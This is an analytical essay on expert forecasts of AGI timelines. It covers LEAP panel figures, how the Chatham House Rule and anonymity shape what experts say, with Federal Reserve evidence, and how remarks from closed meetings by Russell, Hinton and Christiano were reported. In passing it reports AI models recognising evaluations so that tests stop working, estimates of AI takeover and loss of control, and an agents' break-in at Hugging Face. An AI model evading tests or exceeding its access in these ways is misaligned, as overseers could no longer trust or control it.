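In LEAP's eighth wave, panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if it can outperform 90th-percentile professionals (by 2025 standards) in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

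The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but with a median year of 2047.

To remove the condition, multiply the two probabilities. If A is the event that the panel agrees before 2100 and T is the year in which it does so, then for any year t up to 2100

P(T ≤ t) = P(A) × P(T ≤ t | A)

The table applies this to the experts' published points for 2039, 2050 and 2065. Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2065 points puts the unconditional median halfway, in about 2057.

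| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The true crossing point on such a curve is probably a little earlier than 2057, because the published points suggest that the curve rises more slowly over time. The same multiplication gives 40% by 2047 for superforecasters.

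This calculation treats the medians as if they were one person's answers. In a hypothetical example, two panels have three people each. In both, the median chance of agreement is 80% and the median conditional chance by 2050 is 50%.

| | Chance of agreement before 2100 | Conditional chance by 2050 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 50%, 80%, 95% | 20%, 50%, 90% | 10%, 40%, 86% |
| Second panel | 50%, 80%, 95% | 50%, 20%, 90% | 25%, 16%, 86% |

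The median of the products is 40% in the first panel but 25% in the second. The shortcut works for the first panel because its members rank in the same order on both questions, so the person most confident of agreement also expects it soonest. That seems a reasonable guess about real experts too, so 40% is probably close. The institute could settle this by multiplying each panellist's two answers before taking the median.

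Unlike the scenario question, the question asks for the probability of a single event, so there is no share of votes to mistake for a probability. But that event is the panel's agreement, not AGI itself. Agreement could come years after the system if experts dispute whether it covers every occupation or whether its price is low enough. It could also come too early if a majority accepts a system that fails in some occupation nobody has tested. The researchers in the Cybernews poll already disagreed about whether AGI exists, so experts may well keep disagreeing after a system meets the definition.

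A delay in recognition would matter more for the median year than for the 80%. If experts expect the panel to take three years to agree, a forecast of agreement in 2050 implies AGI in 2047. The institute also plans to run the panel only until 2028, so for nearly all the years in question respondents have to imagine what a similar group of experts would think. The 2057 estimate is thus best read as the year by which experts are about as likely as not to agree that AGI has arrived, with AGI itself perhaps somewhat earlier.

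### Experts and superforecasters

In LEAP's first three waves, superforecasters and experts mostly gave similar forecasts. Where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. By the eighth wave, however, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for AGI and for an AI model that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Their median year for the software milestone was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by nearly twice as much as experts had.

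Forecasts differed little by type of expert. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers two groups at a time, 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. The institute reports finding no systematic differences, which counts against the common belief that economists are sceptical and company staff optimistic. But with only 57 to 97 people per group in a typical wave, moderate differences could easily go undetected. The panel also includes too few staff from the leading AI companies to test whether they are more optimistic.

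Most of the disagreement is within the groups. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI will substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous open problems in mathematics) by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less. A reader could therefore predict a panellist's forecast much better from her reasons than from the fact that she is an economist.

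The similar AGI medians of the two groups are weaker support for a date around 2050 than they may seem, because the forecasts may not be independent. Superforecasters have a record of good judgement, and fewer of them have a career that depends on AI, so their agreement with the experts adds some support. But a superforecaster who knows little about AI would sensibly start with what the experts say, and both groups can read the same benchmark results and published LEAP reports. The institute could check for this by counting how many of the superforecasters' written reasons rely on expert opinion.

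## Rules against naming speakers, and their effect on what experts say

LEAP's panellists answer on their own, so the organisers can keep each person's forecasts private. At a meeting, everyone hears who says what, so an organiser who wants people to speak freely has to restrict what attendees repeat afterwards.

Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, defines the three usual conditions in its code of conduct for members (2024). Suppose Eva, an engineer at an AI company, says at a meeting that human-level AI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030.

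| Condition | What another participant may publish |
|---|---|
| On the record | Eva, an engineer at this company, puts the chance at 30% |
| Chatham House Rule | One participant put the chance at 30% |
| Off the record | Nothing that Eva said |

The institute's meetings are normally on the record, and only a small proportion use the Rule. The institute may go off the record when it considers the Rule too weak. Elsewhere people use "off the record" more loosely, and some take it to mean only that nobody will name the source. A speaker who relies on the phrase should first check that everyone understands it the same way.

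### The text and its revisions

Under the current Chatham House Rule, as published on the Chatham House website, participants are "free to use the information received" as long as they reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of anyone who spoke or attended. The rule can apply to all or part of a meeting.

The institute adopted the Rule in 1927 and, according to the encyclopaedia article *Chatham House Rule*, revised it in October 1992 and in 2002. Chatham House's *Our history* prints today's wording next to the year 1927, but that can hardly be the original if the institute has revised it twice since.

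The 1992 version of the rule, as posted on Chatham House's website in 2001, also forbade participants to mention "that the information was received at a meeting of the Institute". Today's text has no such clause, so the institute presumably dropped it in 2002.

Under the older wording, someone who had heard Eva could report a 30% estimate but not say where it came from. Now they can write that a participant gave it at a particular meeting in a particular month. This tells readers how old the estimate is and what kind of event it came from. Readers can also see when two articles quote the same meeting. Under the 1992 text, they could easily have mistaken two reports of one remark for independent sources.

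Eva loses some protection in exchange. A reader who doesn't know where she spoke has to consider every expert in the field, but one who knows the meeting and has seen its guest list may have to consider only forty people.

The older clause is still in circulation. *The Chatham House Rule*, from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, lists it as one of two conditions. A participant who knows only the current text could therefore break the agreed terms by mentioning the event. Chatham House advises hosts to put the agreement in writing and to read the Rule out or send it to everyone beforehand, which would prevent this.

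### What participants may repeat

The Chatham House Rule allows participants to quote what they heard in a meeting and even post it online, according to Britain's Institute of Directors. Its *What does the Chatham House Rule actually mean* describes the belief that the Rule makes a meeting secret as a common misconception.

Avoiding indirect identification is harder. If only one economist attended, "an economist at the meeting" identifies her. If three people came from AI companies, "someone from an AI company" leaves three candidates, and anyone who knows them can probably guess which one spoke. This is a good reason for the Rule to protect affiliations as well as names.

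The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Symposium on Cybersecurity & Data Protection in Humanitarian Action* (2022) allowed participants to post about the discussions as long as they didn't identify anyone, directly or indirectly. Participants could not publish the attendance list, and they needed explicit consent from anyone they showed in a photograph or quoted by name.

The organisers were open about who spoke in the plenary sessions and kept secret only who said what in discussion. This is looser than the text of the Rule, which covers the identity of every participant, but it fits what the institute calls the Rule's guiding spirit, which is to share the information without revealing who said it.

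Other hosts add their own restrictions. According to its *Chatham House Rule*, the research institute Resources for the Future (RFF) limits the circulation of speaker lists and agendas. It records confidential meetings only to help with note-taking, leaves names and affiliations out of the notes, and gives the notes only to participants who ask.

The Rule doesn't require any of this. Participants don't have to keep notes, and someone who repeats Eva's forecast doesn't have to repeat the objection that another participant raised a minute later.

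Enforcement depends on the host. Chatham House can discipline members who break the Rule, end their membership in serious cases, and exclude guests from future events. It accepts no responsibility for breaches at meetings it doesn't host. Some other organisations have no sanctions, and the institute acknowledged on its 2001 page that the Rule then works only if people see it as "morally binding". Any host can stop inviting someone, but must first find out who broke the Rule, and people who leak names usually do so anonymously.

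### Why a name might change a forecast

Nobody will know for years, perhaps decades, whether a forecast of human-level AI was right. Until then, people can judge a named forecaster only by how the forecast sounds. The forecaster's manager may dislike a date that contradicts what the company tells investors. A funder may think less of someone far from the consensus, while a journalist may prefer to interview someone with a startling date. All of them give the forecaster a reason to publish a date they don't quite believe.

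Economists call the motive to protect or improve one's professional reputation "career concerns". *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) reviews the theory, which predicts that these concerns make some people conform and others exaggerate. Experts who are unsure of their own ability tend to follow the group, because being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong with everybody else. Experts who know how good they are may instead take an unexpected position to look clever, even when they know their information is poor.

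Publicity strengthens whichever tendency a person already has. It should affect newcomers most, because outsiders have not yet formed an opinion of them. Publicity also has a benefit in these models, because people prepare more thoroughly when others can see how well they perform.

A simple formula shows how these pressures combine. Suppose the forecast that Eva gives, r, is a weighted average:

r = (ab + pc + qg) / (a + p + q)

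Here b is the probability she believes, c is the one that would most please her audience outside the meeting, and g is the one that would most please the people in the room. The weights a, p and q reflect how much she cares about being right, pleasing the outside audience and pleasing the people in the room. In this invented example, b is 20%, c is 50% and g is 40%.

| Condition | a | p | q | Forecast she gives |
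|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 2 | 1 | 1 | 32.5% |
| Unnamed, just as careful | 2 | 0 | 1 | 26.7% |
| Unnamed, much less careful | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 33.3% |
| Secret ballot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

The Chatham House Rule removes pressure from people outside the meeting, but not from the other participants. It may also make Eva less careful, because nobody in 2030 will be able to check her 2026 forecast if it is attributed only to "one participant". In the third row, the loss of care outweighs the reduced pressure, so her unnamed forecast is slightly further from her belief than her named one.

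Some speakers mainly want to persuade the other people in the room. An executive who wants a new policy may gain more from convincing three officials at the meeting than from a newspaper interview. Under the Rule, he can give them a dramatic date for human-level AI without having to defend it in public later.

Hosts generally believe that the Rule makes people more candid. RFF reports that participants have found it useful for learning where other organisations stand and for adjusting their own positions. This testimony is some evidence, but RFF has an interest in its meetings being useful and does not compare them with meetings on the record.

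### The Federal Reserve after 1993

Better evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States. It has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at any one time. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased.

In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, committee chair Alan Greenspan revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later applied the same policy to new ones. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

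The episode is a good natural experiment because the news surprised all but a few members and the committee had not made the change out of dissatisfaction with its discussions. Researchers can compare what the same people said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said when they knew anyone could eventually read them.

Meade and Stasavage (2004), in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, studied disagreement among members. Formal votes are nearly always unanimous or close to it, so they reveal little about disagreement. Meade had therefore read the 1989 to 1997 transcripts and recorded whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposal during the discussion or wanted a higher or lower interest rate. She and Stasavage found that members became more reluctant to voice dissent after the change, both about the current rate and about the committee's leaning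 on future policy.

Hansen and colleagues examined the same eight years but measured more than dissent. They counted the words, statements, questions and numbers in each member's remarks. They also used a topic model, which statistically groups words that tend to occur together, to estimate which subjects each member discussed. They separated the two main parts of each meeting. In the first, members present prepared views on the economy. In the second, they respond to the chair's proposal on interest rates, which leaves less room for preparation.

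Simply comparing before and after could mislead, because the economy also moved through its cycle and staff began to edit the transcripts lightly, perhaps removing short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newcomers with members who had 20 more years of experience at the Federal Reserve. The economy and the editing should affect both groups, but newcomers have more of a reputation to build.

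The table shows the changes as percentages of the average before November 1993, for the 19 members who were serving at the time.

| Measure | Economy: all members | Economy: newcomers relative to veterans | Policy: all members | Policy: newcomers relative to veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% (weak evidence) | No clear change | +30% | No clear change |
| Statements | No clear change | No clear change | −16% | −34% |
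| Questions | No clear change | No clear change | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | Not measured | No clear change | +3.5% |

In the policy discussion, members made about one fewer statement per meeting, down from an average of roughly six, but they spoke at greater length and asked fewer questions. The discussion became more like a series of short speeches. Newcomers withdrew from the exchange more than veterans and kept to a narrower range of subjects. These changes look like the sterility Greenspan had feared.

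When discussing the economy, newcomers cited more figures than before and covered a wider range of subjects than their colleagues. Hansen and colleagues take this as a sign that publicity made the newcomers prepare more.

That is plausible, but the increase in newcomers' use of numbers is less certain than the table suggests. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found a similar rise in this part of the meeting. That rise was not statistically significant and may be noise, but it makes the later one less convincing.

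The two studies only partly agree on dissent. Hansen and colleagues used the subjects each member raised to estimate how likely that member was to agree with Greenspan. For the average member, this likelihood hardly changed after 1993, although Meade and Stasavage had found a general decline in dissent. Newcomers did become more likely to agree, relative to veterans. But when Hansen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Meade and Stasavage's measure, the difference was in the same direction and not statistically significant.

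Publicity probably discouraged some dissent, particularly among newcomers, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that publicity changed how members talked.

### Did the discussions get better or worse?

If publicity makes people both better prepared and less frank, it could improve or worsen a discussion overall. Hansen and colleagues tried to settle this by measuring influence, reasoning that when a member says something informative, colleagues will take up the same subjects later. By this measure, newcomers gained influence after 1993 over both the committee as a whole and Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that the benefit of preparation outweighed the loss of candour.

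The conclusion depends partly on comparisons between one meeting's policy discussion and the next, which could reflect conformity instead of influence. A committee's concerns carry over from meeting to meeting, so if a newcomer starts to raise the same subjects as everyone else, the newcomer's remarks will also resemble what everyone else says six weeks later. The largest gains in apparent influence appear under the one measure of similarity by which newcomers had clearly become more like their colleagues in the policy discussion, as one would expect if they were conforming.

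Comparisons within a single meeting are less open to this objection. They relate what newcomers said about the economy, a topic on which newcomers had become less like their colleagues, to what the committee then said about policy. In these comparisons, newcomers' influence on the committee rose by 2% to 7%, depending on the measure. Only one measure shows an increase in their influence on Greenspan, and the evidence for that is weak. The discussions don't seem to have become useless, but these results don't show that publicity clearly improved them.

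Frank discussion might also have moved out of the meeting. Greenspan used to visit the governors, who work in Washington, one by one in the week before the committee met. Hansen and colleagues checked whether these visits could explain their results. They left out the governors and analysed only Greenspan and the presidents of the regional banks, and the main results became stronger.

### Named and anonymous economic forecasters

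The FOMC studies examine discussion rather than forecasts such as AI timelines. *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, by Lamont, tested whether reputation affects the forecasts that economists publish. It used a survey in *Business Week*, which printed the forecasters' names. As forecasters became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate. Lamont concludes that they were partly trying to influence what others thought of their ability.

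Stark repeated the test in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997). That survey, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, doesn't reveal who made which forecast. Stark's results contradicted Lamont's. He argues that a difference in the surveys' methods points to a more general theory that would explain both.

Anonymity could explain that difference, because an established forecaster can get attention from a bold prediction in a magazine but not from one that nobody can trace to him. But no one assigned forecasters at random to the two surveys, and the surveys may also differ in who takes part or how seriously people take the questions. The contrast therefore doesn't prove that naming forecasters caused the difference.

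The veterans' bolder forecasts in Lamont's study turned out worse, but this need not mean that the veterans were showing off. They could have become less accurate just because they stopped copying the consensus. An average of many forecasts tends to be more accurate than most of the individual ones, so a forecaster who copies the consensus will usually beat one who honestly reports a private view.

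When pooling forecasts, an honest forecast that differs from the rest is more useful than an accurate one copied from someone else. If ten people report what they think, their errors partly cancel, but if nine of them repeat the tenth, the average contains only one person's information, however well the nine score individually. A rule that encouraged people to say what they think could therefore make individual forecasts worse but the group's average better.

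### What carries over to AI timelines

These studies concern economists, so their results can't be applied directly to AI researchers. But the circumstances at the Federal Reserve are fairly close to those of a meeting under the Chatham House Rule. Before October 1993, the public could read minutes of the committee's meetings, but members did not expect outsiders to read their individual remarks. Afterwards, their remarks were in effect on the record, with a delay.

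The FOMC also differs from most AI meetings because it has to reach a decision. A member who disagrees with the chair's proposal is obstructing that decision, while a guest at an AI meeting who disagrees about the arrival of human-level AI usually isn't obstructing anything. FOMC members also meet eight times a year, and preparing is part of their job. A researcher attending a weekend meeting may not spend longer on a forecast just because the organisers will print her name.

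Timelines also take much longer to check than economic forecasts. A forecast of next year's inflation can soon be checked, but a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2045 may have retired before anyone can tell whether the prediction was right. Being named therefore puts less pressure on an AI forecaster to be accurate, while the rewards for a popular or striking date come immediately. If that's right, anonymity is more useful for timelines than for ordinary economic forecasts.

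This evidence does not show whether experts would give earlier or later timelines if they spoke candidly, so a reader who suspects that a published forecast is not quite honest cannot tell which way to correct it. An engineer whose employer promises human-level AI within three years might privately expect it to take ten, while a professor in a sceptical department might privately expect it sooner than they say in public.

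The effect of these rules may not appear in the average forecast. If ten experts privately expect human-level AI in 2030 and ten expect it in 2060, but in public each moves their forecast ten years towards the middle, the public forecasts become 2040 and 2050. The average is 2045 in both cases, but the gap between the groups shrinks from thirty years to ten. Closed meetings could therefore be more useful for finding out how much experts disagree, and why, than for improving the average forecast.

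The Rule may also change who attends. Some company staff may not be free to discuss their work in public, and a few such people could add more to a meeting than greater frankness from everyone else. The FOMC studies provide no evidence on this, because the committee's members had to attend whatever the rules were.

Organisers could test directly whether naming experts changes the timelines they give. They could ask everyone to agree in advance that their forecast might appear with their name. Then, before anyone fills in the form, they could randomly tell half the group that their names will appear and the other half that they won't. Organisers would have to pool results from several meetings, because a single meeting is too small to detect a moderate difference.

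### Hidden from whom?

People often call answers "anonymous" without saying who cannot trace them. The public, the other participants and the person collecting the answers may each know different things about who gave which answer.

| Setting | Can the public link an answer to a person? | Can colleagues? | Can the collector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion under the Chatham House Rule | No | Yes | Yes |
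| FOMC discussion, as members understood it before October 1993 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delphi round | No | No | Usually |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | No | No | Yes |
| Unsigned paper form | No | No | Not normally |

Anonymity towards the public protects Eva from journalists, investors and any managers who weren't at the meeting, but not from a senior colleague who was. University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) attributes the committee's united front largely to the power of its chair, who hears what members say whether or not anyone publishes a transcript. If an AI meeting includes the main funder of half the people present, those people will probably still care what the funder thinks, even under the Chatham House Rule.

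Delphi studies and secret ballots deal with pressure from colleagues by hiding who gave which answer. A meeting can easily combine a discussion under the Chatham House Rule with a written poll in which nobody else in the room sees a participant's answers. The poll protects participants better than the discussion does, so a difference between the two might show what they were unwilling to say aloud.

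Hiding experts' names from the organiser matters most when the organiser controls jobs or grants. But an organiser who can't match forms to people can't check whether someone answered twice, ask the same people again next year, or find out in 2035 which of them were right. Code numbers solve most of these problems if someone outside the organising team keeps the list of names.

Codes also make it possible to hold experts accountable for their forecasts without naming them publicly. Whoever keeps the list matching codes to names could score each forecast once the outcome is known and send the result only to the person who made it. Publishing the names after a delay would give experts a stronger incentive to be careful, but it might also change how they speak. The FOMC's members changed how they spoke even though their transcripts would stay closed for five years.

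## Unattributed accounts of closed meetings

Most closed meetings leave no coded list of forecasts to score later. Outsiders learn what experts said from leaks, participants' written accounts, or politicians who describe the meeting to reporters. These accounts are more like medical case reports than surveys because each covers a single event. An account's value depends on how much of the event a reader can reconstruct from it.

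### Stuart Russell at Davos, 2015

In January 2015 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, attended the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Someone asked him when superintelligent AI, which would surpass human abilities, might arrive, and he guessed that it would come within his children's lifetime. He then stressed that the meeting was under Chatham House rules and that his guess was "strictly off the record". Less than two hours later the *Daily Telegraph* published an article that named him and included pictures of Terminator robots. Russell tells the story in his book *Human Compatible*, and *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020) repeats it.

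Russell invoked two different conditions, and an article that printed his forecast and his name met neither. But the journalist may have heard the remark from a participant, in which case it was the participant who broke the agreement.

Russell took part in at least two sessions on AI that week. One of them, a panel on 22 January, cannot have been the source of the leak, because the World Economic Forum's programme page, *A Brave New World?* (2015), describes it as "on the record and webcast live". News agencies quoted the panel freely, for example in a report in Space War.

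The other session fits better. Robohub's *Robotics, AI in the spotlight at #WEF15 World Economic Forum* (2015) lists a session by the University of California, Berkeley, among the untelevised sessions. The session was about whether machines would make better decisions than humans, and its topics included "the realities of artificial superintelligence". Russell led the discussion with the roboticist Ken Goldberg, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the neuroscientist Robert Knight. The magazine Youth Time was almost certainly covering this session when it reported from Davos that Russell had predicted that day that AI would overtake humans, and quoted Gopnik and Goldberg disagreeing with him.

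Russell probably made the remark at the Berkeley session, but Robohub's list mentions no rule about naming speakers, and Youth Time named three of them. Reporters may have been free to quote the session, or Youth Time may have taken its quotations from an outlet that had ignored the rule. Russell could also have given the same answer at a private event missing from the list. The Forum's full timetable would probably show where he made the remark, since he must have spoken within the two hours before the *Telegraph* article appeared.

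Russell expected superintelligence later than the press coverage, with its Terminator pictures, suggested. Youth Time reported that robots would overtake humans in "the near future". Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible* quotes a passage from the book in which Russell gives his timeline as "say eighty years" and calls it considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. Eighty years from the book's publication in 2019 is about 2099. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061. HLMI is a different event, but their earlier date supports Russell's description of himself as cautious.

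Russell's private forecast matches what he has said in public. Such comparisons are rarely possible. The NZ Herald later quoted him as expecting superintelligent machines "in my kid's lifetime", which it took to mean 70 or 80 years, and added that he thought he was probably wrong. He may have wanted the Davos remark kept private because he expected people to misread it, not because it differed from his public view. One case can't show that this is typical, and after the leak he had little reason to hide the forecast.

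The coverage of the session could easily have had a different headline, since Gopnik had said that computers were not yet as smart as a two-year-old. A month later, in Robohub's *Forget Singularity, let’s talk Multiplicity* (2015), Goldberg said that most roboticists considered the idea of computers surpassing humans "nonsense". He named six people at Davos who agreed in principle with his proposal that groups of people and machines should work together, but someone could agree with that and still expect superintelligence. His claim about most roboticists therefore rests on his own impression of the field.

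### The Curve, 2026

The Golden Gate Institute for AI holds an annual conference in Berkeley called The Curve. A few hundred AI researchers, company executives, safety activists, funders, politicians and journalists attended in autumn 2026. Afterwards the institute published a guest post, *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, by Eli Pariser, a writer who had also reported on the previous year's event. Pariser (2026) explains that much of the conference ran under the Chatham House Rule, which is usually why he leaves a speaker unnamed. He offers to add the name of anyone who wants credit.

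One panel discussed how to monitor and stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models without much human help. It opened with a scenario for the following year:

| Time | What AI agents do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Write most of the code | Design the experiments |
| Mid-2027 | Run most of the experiments | Review summaries |
| End of 2027 | Set the research agenda and do a growing share of the safety work | Not specified |

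In the same scenario, the models recognise when they are being tested, so the tests stop being reliable, and human reviewers stop refusing anything. Pariser writes that "most people I spoke with seemed to buy this timeline". They also seemed to think the process would begin in earnest within three to six months of early October, between January and April 2027, unless something changed.

Pariser words this carefully. "Seemed to" suggests that he inferred at least some of their views from conversation, and he doesn't say how many people he spoke with or what he asked them. The scenario has several parts, and a person can accept its general direction without thinking that all of it will happen on schedule. Someone might give the first of three stages an 80% chance of arriving on time, and each later stage an 80% chance if the one before it does. That person gives the full sequence only a 51%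 chance (0.8³), but might well seem in conversation to accept the timeline.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs the research centre CSET, spoke under her own name. She described a "minimum viable superintelligence", a system that can work with every kind of input, operate on its own for long periods, and keep learning and improving. It would be much better than all humans at many things but not necessarily at everything. She expected it "soon", which Pariser puts at perhaps five to ten years, or 2031 to 2036. He adds that many people at the conference had shorter timelines.

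Toner's forecast and the 2027 scenario are compatible because they concern different thresholds. AI agents could set the research agenda at one company in 2027 and still need years to produce a system that meets her definition. But the scenario is frightening mainly because automated research is supposed to speed up everything that follows. Someone who accepts both dates has to believe that the two events would be at least three years apart even at that faster pace. Pariser does not report whether Toner accepts the 2027 scenario, so Toner may simply disagree with the people who do.

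He also warns readers that he saw only "a small subset of what happened", shaped by his own point of view and interests. He presumably talked to people he knew, or to people who had chosen the same panels and had just heard someone read out a timetable for 2027.

By the end of 2027 it should be fairly clear whether the scenario was right, at least if the companies describe how they do their research. Toner's forecast will take longer to check, but critics can ask her what would count as evidence for or against it, which they can't do with the people Pariser leaves unnamed.

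### How many people are "most"?

Suppose Pariser had spoken to twelve people and nine of them accepted the scenario. Suppose also, generously, that he had drawn the twelve at random from everyone at the conference. The usual 95% interval for the share of attendees who accept it runs between two values of p. At the lower one, a result of nine or more would occur only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed over k = 9, 10, 11 and 12

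where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from twelve. This gives p ≈ 43%. The upper value, at which a result of nine or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, is about 95%. Nine out of twelve sounds like a clear majority, but it is compatible with a conference in which most people reject the scenario.

A writer could also fairly use the word "most" for quite different counts:

| People who agree | Share | 95% interval if drawn at random |
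|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 58% | 28–85% |
| 9 of 12 | 75% | 43–95% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 59–87% |

People at a conference also tend to talk in groups. If the twelve came from four groups of three colleagues, and the colleagues in each group had talked their way to a shared opinion, nine of twelve would amount to only three of four independent opinions. The interval would then run from 19% to 99%.

These intervals cover only random sampling error, not how Pariser came to meet those particular people or how the organisers chose the guests. Printing the count would help. "Nine of the twelve people I asked" is no longer than many phrases writers use instead, and it identifies nobody at a conference of several hundred.

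### Geoffrey Hinton's briefings, 2026

Geoffrey Hinton briefed two groups of politicians in closed meetings in autumn 2026. Readers know that he was the speaker, but they have no transcript of what he told either group.

The first meeting was at the US Capitol on 16 September. Stan (2026) announced beforehand, in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, that Senator Sanders had invited Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software platform Hugging Face. Stan describes the briefing as bipartisan. Fourlis (2026) writes in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* that only one Republican senator came and that the meeting produced no minutes or sworn testimony.

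The most widely repeated remark was Hinton's answer when someone asked how long lawmakers had to act: "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which relays a report by NBC News, places this in the closed briefing, while Fourlis places it in Hinton's comments to reporters afterwards. If Fourlis is right, the remark was a public statement, and almost nothing Hinton said inside the briefing has become public.

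Hinton also said that people used to predict superintelligence in 30 or 50 years, and later in 10 or 20, but that now "a lot of the researchers are saying only a few years". He was summarizing other people's forecasts, and he cited no survey and named no researchers.

Some newspapers merged the two remarks. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, also based on NBC's report, runs the quotations together, so that "maybe a year" appears to be the time until superintelligence arrives, although two sentences earlier it correctly describes the year as the time left to introduce safeguards. According to the summary in Mathrubhumi's *AI-യെ നിയന്ത്രണ വിധേയമാക്കണോ?* (2026), AI could escape human control within a year. This turns a deadline for legislation into a forecast about technology. The two can differ by years, because laws take time to write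 and have to be in force before the danger arrives.

The second briefing took place in Dublin on 13 November, at an informal summit of EU leaders. Arab News' *EU leaders to hold first ever talks on AI in Dublin* lists two outside guests. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, was to discuss the economy, and Hinton was to join the discussion of society and security.

Two days earlier, Hinton had said in public what he intended to tell them. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) reports that he had attended lectures by the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought "it" could happen in the next 18 months. Hinton called this terrifying and promised to pass it on to a group of government leaders that Friday. In a fuller version of the quotation, in Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*, Hinton says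 he had been telling people that AI would become smarter than humans, and that this might happen within ten years.

Nobody who attended the summit has confirmed that Hinton mentioned the 18 months. The Irish premier, Micheál Martin, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, both described his talk that day. McCurry reports in *AI should be for benefit rather than 'ruination' of mankind* that they recalled a warning about "runaway AI" and a call for global regulation, but neither mentioned a date. Știrile ProTV nevertheless opens its story, which it credits to *The Telegraph*, by saying that Hinton warned the leaders of a possible AI takeover within three years. The three-year figure in the body of the story comes from Christiano's lecture in Toronto, and Hinton's quoted comments about timing predate the summit.

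At least five different claims therefore circulated under Hinton's name:

| Time | Whose claim | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | Hinton | AI might become smarter than people |
| "Only a few years" | Unnamed researchers, according to Hinton | Superintelligence arrives |
| "Maybe a year" | Hinton | Time left for lawmakers to act |
| 6 to 18 months | Christiano | A real chance of AI systems that humanity could not defeat |
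| Three years | Christiano | A high risk of AI takeover |

### What Christiano meant by 18 months

Christiano's claim changed meaning when Hinton repeated it. Hinton was discussing when AI will be smarter than people, and said Christiano thought it might happen in 18 months. But at an October press briefing, reported in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano spoke of "a real chance" that within roughly six to 18 months there will be AI systems so capable that, if they fought humans openly, "it would be very hard for humanity to prevail". He was describing the balance of power between people and machines, and a system might win such a fight through hacking and sheer numbers while still being unable to do many human jobs. He was also describing a chance, not the year in which the event is most likely.

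He comes closer to giving a timeline for human-level AI in his lectures. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his suggestion that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything within four years of the lecture, or by late 2030. He thinks this could happen but gives no probability.

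He also qualified his remarks about takeover. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports him as saying that he has no mathematical model and that any figure is "a subjective opinion". He compared the risk to a coin toss if the industry builds AI by the fastest possible route, but he thinks the true risk is much lower because he doesn't expect it to go that fast. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. A straight line between those figures gives about 7% within 18 months.

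His estimate for the October claim should be at least as high as that 7% chance of takeover, because AI systems might be capable of defeating humanity and never try. He has also grown more worried. In September he gave sustained acceleration of AI progress a 50% chance, and by November he said about two thirds, though he stressed that his data were weak. Still, the September figures suggest how far "this could happen in 18 months" might be from "this will probably happen in 18 months". A head of government who heard only Hinton's version could not have known which was meant.

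The organisers recorded Christiano's lectures and put them online, and Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published them in full in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Readers can therefore easily check what Christiano said, and are better placed to do so than the leaders were, but it's nearly impossible to check what Hinton told the summit about it.

### Repetition, silence and interest

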